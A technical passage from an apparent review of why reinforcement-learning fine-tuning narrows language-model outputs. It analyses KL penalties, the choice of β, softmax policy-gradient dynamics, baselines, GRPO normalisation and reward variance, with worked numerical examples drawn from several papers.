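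Their first result concerns outputs that are equally likely under the reference model. A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used setting, makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which remains possible but will never be sampled in practice. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, a low β produced the predicted collapse onto the highest reward. A high β covered more of the good outputs but also left more probability on bad ones.

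The severity of this trade-off depends on the rewards and the number of bad outputs. For the three knock-knock jokes with rewards of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.30, equally likely at the start, β = 0.1 works well. The optimal policy produces the first two 52% and 47% of the time, and the bad one 0.3%. If there are 999 more jokes as bad as the third, and all the jokes are equally likely at the start, the bad jokes together make up 76% of the output at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 they drop to 2%, and the two good jokes get 54% and 44%. At β = 0.01 the split between the good jokes widens to 73% and 27%, and at β = 0.001 the first is 22,000 times as likely as the second, so almost all variety is lost. A range of β gives variety without many bad jokes, but a developer has to find it.

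The second result is that two outputs with the same reward keep their reference odds at the optimum, whatever β is, because the exponential in the ratio rule equals 1. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times less often than another, that solution will still be 15 times rarer at the optimum, however weak the penalty is. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a second route to collapse, but it is milder than the first because the optimum keeps the existing imbalance without making it worse.

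If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which output wins. In their example one group of outputs has a reward of 0.75, and another has a reward of 1 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

$$\beta = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{\log \rho_1 - \log \rho_2} = \frac{0.25}{1.90} \approx 0.132.$$

At β = 0.15 the familiar outputs are still more likely, by 1.3 to 1. At β = 0.10 the better-rewarded ones are more likely by 1.8 to 1, and at β = 0.01 by about ten billion to 1. The β that makes two outputs equally likely differs between prompts and between pairs of outputs for the same prompt, so no single value can balance them all. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same equation to design MARA, a change to the reward that gives all sufficiently good outputs equal probability.

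Sinha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), writing that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. This is right when rewards differ but less convincing for exact ties, where even a tiny penalty is enough to select the reference model's proportions.

One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues produced more collapse than their theory of the optimum can easily explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up with a single answer, most often 1, which the model had favoured before training. But the two answers have the same reward, so the optimum keeps their original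 odds, and a model that started at 70/30 should end at 70/30. Unless the original odds were already extreme, the updates must have carried these runs past the optimum. Any run that settled on 2 also reversed the reference model's preference.

### Does the direction of the KL matter?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖ρ), averages over the policy's samples, while forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), averages over the reference model's samples. Textbooks associate reverse KL with picking one mode and forward KL with covering all of them, so a forward penalty seems like an obvious way to prevent collapse.

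The textbook picture comes from fitting a restricted model to a complicated target, for instance a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't carry over. A sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks, and then either direction leads to the same answer. And in reinforcement learning the penalty measures distance from the reference model, while the distribution that training aims for also depends on the reward. Swapping the direction changes the target itself. With a forward penalty the optimum is

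$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\beta\, \rho(y|x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one output with the highest reward.)

If two outputs have the same reward, they also have the same denominator, so a forward penalty preserves their odds under the reference policy, as a reverse penalty does. If the rewards differ, a small β brings Λ close to the highest reward, and the best output gets nearly all the probability. With either penalty, the optimum can be varied or narrow, depending on β.

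The reverse and forward penalties narrow the output at different rates. In the 60/40 example with equal reference odds, both give A about 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, B's share is 1.7% under the reverse penalty and 11% under the forward one. At β = 0.01, it is about one in 4 × 10¹⁷ under the reverse penalty and 1.2% under the forward one. As β falls, B's share eventually shrinks in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially under the reverse penalty. A developer who uses a very small β therefore has some reason to prefer the forward penalty, though it doesn't remove the underlying tendency to narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that some versions of GRPO may have been estimating a forward penalty by accident.

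### What the penalty selects when answers are right or wrong

With an answer checker and no penalty, all policies that produce only correct outputs are equally optimal. Dymetman shows that a small penalty picks out one of them. The penalised optimum multiplies the original probability of each correct output by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. In his toy problem with five outputs, β = 0.5 raises the probabilities of the three correct ones from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.18, 0.39 and 0.32, and lowers each wrong one from 0.25 to 0.06. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the wrong outputs approach zero and those of the correct ones approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

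That limit is the filtered model, the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong output. The correct outputs keep their relative probabilities. Of all policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, equal to −log of the reference model's accuracy. Here that divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for a policy that always gives the first output.

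With any β above zero, the filtered model beats that repetitive policy, but only by 1.61β, which is less than 0.002 points of reward at β = 0.001. Even a small difference in accuracy outweighs an advantage this slight. Of the two candidates in this problem that sometimes make mistakes, the varied one is right 93% of the time and the narrow one 98%. The narrow policy's KL divergence is about 0.78 nats larger, so the penalty outweighs its 5-point advantage in accuracy only when β is above about 0.064.

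### Choosing β by the accuracy it aims for

For an answer checker, Dymetman gives an exact formula that connects β to the share of correct outputs at the optimum. If the reference model is right with probability A₁ and the target share is μ, then

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A_1}{A_1}.$$

The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). Raising the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which requires β ≈ 0.23. Starting from 50%, the factor is 9 and β ≈ 0.45. If the reference model is already at 90%, the required β is infinite and the policy stays at the reference model.

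Dymetman concludes that developers should think in terms of the target share, since the same β has different effects on different reference models. Its effect also varies between prompts. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems. At β = 0.23, a problem that the reference model solves half the time has an optimal success rate of 99%, while one that it solves 1% of the time reaches only 45%. A developer who wants high accuracy on the hard problems has to lower β, which weakens the preference for the filtered model on all the others. Using the formula also requires an estimate of A₁, which developers can get by running the checker on a batch of the reference model's outputs.

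In theory, the KL penalty seems well suited to checkable problems, because the optimal policy for a small β has nearly perfect accuracy and keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers. But that policy is the best of all possible distributions, and a language model with a limited number of parameters can't represent all of them.

### When the policy cannot represent the filtered model

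A language model writes from left to right, so to imitate the filtered model it has to adjust each token's probability for the chance that the solution will end up correct. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin a solution in two ways, and gets the right answer 90% of the time after the first and 30% after the second. The filtered model begins in the first way 75% of the time (0.9 divided by 1.2). A policy that matches it would have to encode these chances of success at every point in every solution. Memorising one correct solution is much easier, because the policy only has to make the next token of that solution very likely at each step. Dymetman cites proofs that for some models and simple checkers, no standard left-to-right model can match the filtered model.

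Dymetman argues that a small β can cause collapse when the family of models is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't include the target. The penalised objective is accuracy minus β times the KL divergence. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One gives varied answers, is right 96% of the time and has a divergence of 1 nat. The other repeats one correct solution, is right 99.9% of the time and has a divergence of 6 nats. The second policy gains 0.039 in accuracy but incurs an extra penalty of 5β, so it scores higher whenever β is below 0.0078. The filtered model would be more accurate than either and would score highest at a small enough β, but training can't reach it. Lowering β gives accuracy more weight, which favours narrow policies because they are the most accurate ones that training can reach.

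### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman illustrates the argument with a model small enough to calculate exactly. Each output is three tokens long and each token is 0, 1 or 2, which makes 27 possible sequences. An output is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the sequences. The reference model has mildly uneven random probabilities, its third token can depend on both earlier tokens, and about 35% of its outputs are correct. The policy can't represent the filtered model because its third token depends only on the second, not on the first.

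He started the policy close to the reference model and trained it for 8,000 steps at different values of β. At each step he calculated the gradient from all 27 sequences, so there was no sampling error. The table gives entropy in nats and the corresponding effective number of sequences.

| β | Entropy | Effective number | What the policy produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 12.4 | 000 in 37% of outputs, the rest spread widely |
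| 0.2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |

For comparison, the policy's entropy is about 3.1 nats, or 22 effective sequences, when it is near the reference model, and the filtered model's is about 2.0 nats, or a little over 7. Lowering β made the policy almost perfectly accurate, but eventually it produced the same sequence almost every time. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models. At β = 0.02, average accuracy was 99.6% and average entropy was 0.23 nats.

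Part of this collapse follows from what the policy can represent. To always be right, the policy has to make the second token reveal the first, so it can produce at most three different sequences, for example 000, 111 and 222 if it copies each token. This explains the result at β = 0.2.

The limits of the policy don't explain the step from three sequences to one. A policy that produces all three in the reference model's proportions is just as accurate as one that always produces 000, and its KL divergence is smaller, so its penalised score is higher at every β above zero. The trained policy could have come arbitrarily close to this distribution, but training at small β didn't reach it. The most extreme results in the table therefore come from the path that training took as well as the limits of the policy.

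Dymetman also looked for the policies of the same restricted type that come closest to the filtered model. The best one he found was 0.37 away, measured by how much probability would have to move to make the two match, while the policies trained at small β were about 0.67 away. He takes this as evidence that the collapse comes from the objective and not just the policy type. The policy that minimised forward KL from the filtered model also kept far more of its variety, but it was right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. A user who needs correct answers would prefer the policy that always outputs 000. In this example, the restriction forces a choice between accuracy and variety, so a different objective can't restore the lost variety without giving up accuracy.

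Forward KL here measures distance from the filtered model for a policy that can't match it, which is the situation the textbook picture describes. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a different use of forward KL, as a penalty. The two papers are therefore compatible, even though one plays down the direction of the divergence and the other stresses it. Reverse KL can't be used to measure this distance because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer nonzero probability. Dymetman thinks the most promising alternative is to train directly toward the filtered model with another divergence.

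He calls the link between a small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. In his toy experiment, the policy lacks access to the one token it needs, whereas a large language model has access to everything it has written. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how far such a model would fall short of the filtered model on real problems, which is still unknown.

In a further test, Dymetman let the policy use both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model. Training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. He explains that the gradient toward higher accuracy is so steep early on that the policy is nearly stuck on one output before it gets close to the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β led to much less collapse. The gradients were exact and the policy could represent the optimum, so neither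 sampling error nor a limited policy can explain these results. They also suggest that lowering β in stages could preserve more variety than starting with a very small one, although Dymetman didn't pursue the idea beyond this example.

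## Why are outputs that are already likely reinforced most?

In some experiments, policies collapsed further than the optimum requires. The policies trained to answer 1 or 2 mostly ended on one number, although both earned the same reward. Dymetman's policy collapsed under exact gradients even though it could have represented the filtered model. Explaining these cases requires looking at the updates.

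An output receives a reward only when the policy produces it. If one correct answer makes up 30 of 100 samples and another makes up 20, the first is rewarded 30 times and the second 20 times. Whether this widens the gap between their probabilities depends on how the update changes probabilities in response to rewards.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose that, for one prompt, the policy gives each output i its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and sets the probabilities by the softmax formula

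$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

This is a simplification, since a language model applies a softmax to tokens and not to whole outputs. Raising zᵢ a little increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Adding up the effects on the expected reward J gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i\,a_i,$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward and aᵢ is the advantage of output i. Exact gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate. The log odds of two outputs are just zᵢ − zⱼ, so

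$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j.$$

The gradient is a standard result, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts from it. The log-odds rule is the main theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. That paper's abstract gives a simpler version that uses only the difference in rewards and leaves out the probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, which matter most when the rewards are equal.

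Take two correct outputs with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and treat all wrong outputs as a single outcome with probability 0.5. The average reward is 0.5. One step of size 1 has these effects:

| Output | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first | 0.30 | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0.36 |
| Correct, second | 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.23 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.41 |

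Both correct outputs become more likely, but the odds between them rise from 1.50 to about 1.58 even though their rewards are equal. The opposite happens among outputs with below-average rewards. If two outputs are equally bad, the probability of the likelier one falls by a larger factor, so their odds move toward even.

A likely output can also gain probability faster than a better but less likely one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward at the start is about 0.15, so the logit of the best option rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.85 and that of the second-best at 0.05 × 0.75, more than four times as fast. The policy moved toward the second-best option and took over 7,000 steps to move away from it. When the two good options swapped starting probabilities, the policy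 was close to the optimum after 100 steps. In tasks with many successive decisions, the delay can be exponentially long, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023). A long run can therefore end with the policy still favoring an inferior output, even with a deterministic reward and no sampling error.

### Is collapse inevitable?

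Sinha and colleagues argue that this feedback makes collapse inevitable. An outcome that is slightly more likely than the others gets a larger update, which increases both its probability and its next update, until it has all the probability. They claim that this happens even when outcomes have equal rewards, and regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm.

The rule doesn't always reinforce likely outputs most. If every output earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change, however uneven they are. Some output must earn a lower reward for the others to gain probability from it.

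With an answer checker, every correct output has the same advantage, 1 − A at accuracy A, which is positive until the policy stops making mistakes. The log odds between two correct outputs with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ therefore change at the rate (pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − A), in favor of the more likely one. If the probabilities are 0.1 apart, the rate is 0.05 per unit of training time at 50% accuracy and 0.001 at 99%. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the gradient is zero for any policy that produces only correct outputs, so the training dynamics alone determine which of these policies the model approaches.

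How far the odds move before the drift fades can be calculated exactly. For two outputs with equal rewards, the rule keeps the difference between 1/exp(zᵢ) and 1/exp(zⱼ) constant. The sum of all the logits is also constant. Together these fix the odds at each level of accuracy. In the example with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, they develop as follows under continuous gradient ascent:

| Accuracy | Odds of the two correct outputs | Training time |
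|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | about 9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | about 66 |
| 99.9% | 13 | about 560 |
| 99.99% | 38 | about 5,200 |

The odds have no upper limit, so in this idealised case Sinha and colleagues are right that the likelier output eventually gets almost all the probability. But each further tripling of the odds takes about ten times as much training. At 99% accuracy, where a developer might well stop, the second output still has a probability of 17%.

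The growth is also much slower than the exponential divergence they describe. In their argument, the leading output's update grows with its probability, but its advantage shrinks as the policy's average reward approaches that output's reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and no faster.

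Exponential divergence does occur under a different update, the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives its exact form for a softmax policy, which adds a fixed multiple of each output's reward rᵢ to that output's logit. The log odds between two outputs then change in proportion to the difference in their rewards, as in the abstract by Sinha and colleagues. But outputs with equal rewards get the same addition, so the two correct outputs in the example stay at 1.50. Plain gradient ascent does make equally good outputs drift apart, but slowly rather than exponentially, so the claim that the algorithm doesn't matter is false. Mei, Dai and colleagues call the natural gradient a prototype for PPO, but neither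 formula describes PPO exactly, because PPO limits its updates and takes several steps per batch.

With a KL penalty, the updates have a resting point at the tilted distribution, so probability can't keep drifting between equally good outputs forever. An entropy bonus also gives the updates a resting point, and Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent approaches it exponentially fast.

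The penalty doesn't prevent the initial drift, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model. The first step therefore still raises the odds to 1.58. The penalty pulls them back later, but its effect on an output is also multiplied by that output's probability, so it is very weak for an output that has fallen to one in ten thousand. This fits what Dymetman saw when he started training from the reference model with a small β.

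A summary near the end of the paper by Sinha and colleagues makes a milder claim, that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse" even when rewards are equal. The mathematics supports that version. (Their remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs.)

Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has two goals of equal reward. Thirty-five paths lead to goal A and seven to goal B. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early, but by the end nearly all of its samples went to A, whereas a policy that chose evenly among the 42 paths would reach B one time in six. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to A's larger share of the gradient. But if each path had its own logit and all were equally likely, the rule would give every path the same update and leave the odds of A and B unchanged. Something else must have favored A, probably the way paths share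 parameters or the finite samples.

The same complication affects language models. Suppose a model uses two correct solution strategies 30% of the time each, and it always words the first identically but spreads the second evenly over a thousand wordings. If each text had a separate logit, the logit for the first strategy's wording would rise a thousand times as fast as the logit for any wording of the second. A real model reuses its parameters across texts, so reinforcing one wording probably raises similar ones too. The rule therefore shows which way updates can push, but not how fast a particular strategy or style will take over.

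### What finite sampling adds

Exact gradients average over every possible output, whereas real updates use only the few that were sampled from the policy. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the logit changes caused by a single sample. With step size η, the logit of the sampled output changes by η(1 − p)a, where p is its probability and a is its advantage. Every other logit changes by −ηpₒa, where pₒ is that other output's probability.

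In the earlier example, with η = 1, one sample can have three effects on the odds of the correct pair:

- If the policy samples the first correct output, the odds jump from 1.50 to 2.35.
- If it samples the second, they fall to 0.87.
- If it samples a wrong output, both correct outputs gain, the likelier one by more, and the odds rise to 1.58.

The average of these changes, weighted by their probabilities, is the 0.05 increase in log odds from the exact rule. But two of the three single-step changes are about ten times as large as that average, so chance can outweigh the systematic drift over a short run.

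An output is reinforced directly only when the policy samples it. Otherwise, its probability falls when a sampled output scores well and rises when one scores poorly, but the rise is only in proportion to the probability it already has. A correct output with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples, so in most groups its probability can rise only when other outputs score poorly.

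Sampling also breaks ties. Suppose the two correct outputs each start with a probability of 0.25. The exact rule keeps them equal, but a single sample of either one moves the odds to 1.65 to 1, and from then on the exact rule favours the more likely output. Two runs that differ only in their random seeds can therefore settle on different outputs, even if the reward is the same every time.

### Baselines and commitment

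The baseline affects how far one lucky sample shifts the policy. Without a baseline, an output with a reward of 1 becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it, even if every alternative also earns 1. If two such outputs start at even odds, sampling one and taking a step of size 1 changes the odds to 2.7 to 1 in its favor. These updates cancel on average, but nothing restores even odds, and the updates usually get smaller as one output becomes dominant. The policy therefore tends to linger where one output is much more likely than the other.

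Subtracting the group's average reward removes the updates from groups whose samples all receive the same reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows this for models that reward themselves for agreeing with the majority of their own samples. If all three samples in a group agree, REINFORCE without a baseline still pushes the policy further toward that answer, whereas GRPO, which subtracts the average, makes no change. The arithmetic is the same when the identical rewards come from an answer checker.

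Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce variance, but in *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show that the choice of baseline also affects which policy training ends with. They trained a policy on three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best one. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the value that minimises variance, which gave updates with exactly the same variance. Under sampled natural-gradient updates, the lower baseline quickly made the policy nearly deterministic, and some of the 15 runs ended on the option worth 0.7, whereas every run with the higher baseline reached the best option.

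A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the policy moves away from its latest choice and keeps trying others. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline committed to the wrong option, while runs that used the policy's average reward, the baseline that GRPO estimates, reached the best one, though sometimes slowly.

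An even simpler case has two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. The zero-reward option therefore gets an advantage of +1 each time the policy picks it. Of 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 got stuck on the zero-reward option.

A policy can get stuck on one output permanently because it generates its own training data. Suppose it happens to sample the same output repeatedly. If the combined probability of all other outputs at step t falls as 1/(t + 1), the policy is certain to sample one of them eventually, but if it falls as 1/(t + 1)², there is a 50% chance that it never will. Mei, Dai and colleagues measure this speed by an algorithm's committal rate, the largest power α for which t^α times the other outputs' combined probability stays bounded while the policy keeps sampling the same output.

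They use it to prove a trade-off for algorithms that learn only from their own samples and have no outside information about which output is best. Such an algorithm can reach the best output with certainty, but then its error shrinks no faster than 1/t. If its error shrinks faster, it has some chance of never reaching the best output. Natural gradient is fast with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients and no baseline it can settle on any output. Plain softmax gradient ascent is slower, but the probability that it is far from the optimum goes to zero. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends this by showing that using the policy's average reward as the baseline is enough to make the sampled natural gradient converge to the best output, because it makes the updates less committal, not because it lowers their variance.

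These proofs assume that the same choice always earns the same reward, which Mei, Dai and colleagues list as a significant limitation. The failures they describe can therefore occur without noise in the reward, because random sampling from the policy is enough to cause them. The convergence theorem for plain gradient ascent assumes a single best output, so it does not show that several correct outputs will survive. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite training, and Chung and colleagues found that in practice plain gradient ascent with a negative baseline could stay near the worse option for a long time.

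Chung and colleagues prove that drawing samples from a separate distribution that continues to include every option, and reweighting the updates accordingly, fixes this problem. This is feasible with three options, but a language model has far too many possible outputs to keep sampling them all.

### A reward that pays out again and again

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023, posting as TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn) attribute this effect to the advantage itself. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely, and each update adds the advantage directly to the chosen word's logit. The baseline, a running estimate of the average reward, starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after every episode.

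The model first writes "wedding" and gets an advantage of 1, which raises the probability of "wedding" from 50% to 73%. It then writes "party", whose reward is 0.5 below the baseline, so the probability of "wedding" rises to 82% and the baseline drops to 0.5. The next "wedding" earns 0.5 more than the baseline, which raises its probability to 88%. After the first few episodes the model learns nothing new about weddings, but the same reward keeps producing updates indefinitely, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

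An alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), replaces the shared baseline with a prediction of the reward for the particular output the model chose. The first time the model writes "wedding", the word's logit rises by 1 and its predicted reward becomes 1, so every later "wedding" has an advantage of zero. The logit for "party" likewise rises once, by 0.5, and then stops changing. The model ends up writing "wedding" about 62% of the time. With rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, it ends up choosing pizza 27% of the time and cookies 73%, whereas under PPO the share of cookies would approach 100%.

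From any starting policy, this procedure adds each reward to the corresponding logit, so the final probabilities are proportional to the starting ones times exp(reward). This is the tilted distribution with β = 1, so the method reaches the optimum of a KL-penalised objective without computing a penalty. The learning rates set the effective β. If the prediction moved only halfway to the reward each time, the logit for "wedding" would rise by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which is equivalent to β = 0.5.

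TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn describe their results beyond this two-word case as mixed. They trained a small transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect", to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against its own previous move. The rewards made alternating the best strategy. PPO immediately learned to alternate. ACTDE didn't settle on a pure strategy in any of ten trials. It alternated with high probability at first, then drifted slowly toward more random play. They were inclined to think it was heading for uniform randomness, which they said would be disappointing. A uniform policy avoids collapse, but it no longer favors the better moves. The results were also sensitive to implementation details, and an attempt to compare the methods on language models failed because the models couldn't learn to play the text adventure.

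A commenter on the post disagreed that the oscillating baseline causes mode collapse. He attributed the collapse to exploration, because the policy updates greedily on what it has seen so far, and said the oscillation is a known effect of estimating an average with a constant learning rate. Turner replied that ACTDE converges with the same constant learning rate, so he still thought the oscillation caused the collapse in the toy example.

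Under the log-odds rule, the logit of "wedding" rises without limit even with a perfectly accurate baseline and no oscillation, though more slowly, because "wedding" has a positive advantage as long as "party" has any probability. The commenter is therefore right that the oscillation isn't needed. But better exploration wouldn't stop the probability of "party" from shrinking, since the model already tries both words and trying "party" more often would only confirm that its reward is lower. Poor exploration explains why a policy may settle on an inferior output, as in the experiments of Chung and colleagues, but a policy that has sampled both options concentrates on the better one because doing so increases expected reward. ACTDE avoids this concentration by using a baseline that depends on the sampled output, which changes the expected update and therefore what training optimises.

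Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. Another commenter imagined a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for an action that might injure a coworker. If the robot started out equally likely to choose either action, training with the two-option version of ACTDE would leave it choosing the dangerous one about once in 24,000 times, and further training would never reduce that rate.

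## How does the spread of the sampled responses change what is learned?

Randomness in the policy's sampling lowers the average reward, because one unlucky token can spoil an otherwise good output. But it also produces the differences between outputs that training relies on, since updates come from comparing better outputs with worse ones. As a policy becomes more predictable, its average reward therefore tends to rise, but it tends to learn less from further training.

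### The cost of unlucky tokens

Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the output, for instance through a wrong digit in a calculation. An output of 1,000 tokens then avoids such an error with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If training cuts the chance per token to 0.01%, that probability rises to about 90%. The policy may have learned no new mathematics and only become less likely to stray from what it would usually have written.

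One way to get this gain is to sharpen every distribution. Doubling all the logits squares the odds between any two tokens, so the probability of a token that ruins the output falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and 99.9% of outputs avoid it. The same doubling turns a harmless 60/40 choice between two synonyms into 69/31. Both synonyms earn the same reward, so the objective does not prevent this side effect. Training could in principle suppress only the harmful tokens, but a network reuses its parameters across contexts, and a general increase in confidence may be easier to learn.

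In the discussion under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Christiano similarly guessed that a large part of fine-tuning is the model learning to stick to its temperature-zero answers, because those are the most likely to be correct or reasonable. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. He expected that scaling up all the logits would carry over to new prompts in much the same way as fine-tuning, though he added that fine-tuning does something slightly more sophisticated. If scaling were the whole effect, raising the temperature by the same factor would restore the original model exactly. With text-davinci-002, a higher temperature didn't bring back the other sensible replies, so scaling can't be the whole effect in that model.

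Randomness does more harm in longer outputs. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake and every mistake is final, only about one in 22,000 outputs of 10,000 tokens will be right. A policy that corrects nine out of ten mistakes would get 37% of them right. Some uncertainty is therefore worth keeping, such as a small chance of writing "wait" and checking the last step.

The policy can also raise its average reward by moving to kinds of text where its mistakes matter less. Suppose a story can open in two ways. With the ambitious opening, the story scores 1 if the rest goes well, which happens 60% of the time, and 0 otherwise. With the safe opening, almost any continuation scores 0.7. The updates compare the average scores of the policy's own continuations, 0.6 and 0.7, so they favour the safe opening. If the policy first learned to complete the ambitious story well 90% of the time,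 the updates would favour the ambitious opening instead. But as the safe opening becomes more likely, the policy samples the ambitious one less and has fewer samples from which to learn to complete it. A deterministic reward can therefore steer a policy toward text where mistakes matter less, even when the policy could learn to score higher with another kind.

### Groups in which every output ties

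GRPO usually divides the difference between a reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from that average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

With two correct answers out of eight, this turns the earlier advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. A group whose rewards all tie still contributes nothing, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In groups of eight, all the rewards tie less than 1% of the time when the policy is 50% accurate, 43% of the time at 90% accuracy, and 92% of the time at 99% accuracy. At 1% accuracy they also tie 92% of the time, nearly always because every answer is wrong.

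What is learned depends on how much the rewards of the sampled responses vary, not on how much their texts vary. If a policy writes a thousand different correct solutions, an answer checker gives them all the same reward, so the policy gets no signal. The signal is the strongest possible when the policy alternates between a single right answer and a single wrong one.

In one of Yu and colleagues' 7B runs, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The outputs had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that, because almost every output failed, the groups contained too few differences in reward for the policy to recover.

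In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the same quantity for learned reward models and call it reward variance. It is the variance of the scores over outputs sampled from the policy, or equivalently half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to both the reward model's scores and any true standard of quality, because neither can improve quickly if the policy barely changes.

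Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of output pairs they rank correctly, which ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose a policy produces output A 20% of the time and a worse output B 80% of the time. One reward model ranks every possible pair correctly but scores A only 0.001 above B. Another scores A a full point above B but misranks almost all other pairs, each of which includes an output the policy never produces. Under exact gradient ascent, A's logit initially rises a thousand times faster with the second model. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. They also prove that the best reward model for one policy can work poorly for another, since reward variance depends on what each policy produces.

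The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a separate logit for each output. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some of them, a learned reward model gave better results than the true reward because its scores were further apart. But an inaccurate reward model that separates outputs widely will also lead the policy quickly to outputs it scores too highly, and a wide gap between two acceptable answers eliminates the lower-scoring one sooner.

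### When does entropy fall?

Whether an update makes the next token more or less predictable depends on which tokens it favours. If z(v) is the logit of token v and Δz(v) a small change to it, the entropy H at that position changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big),$$

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. It is positive when likely tokens gain more than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. In the simplest case the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens also have high advantages.

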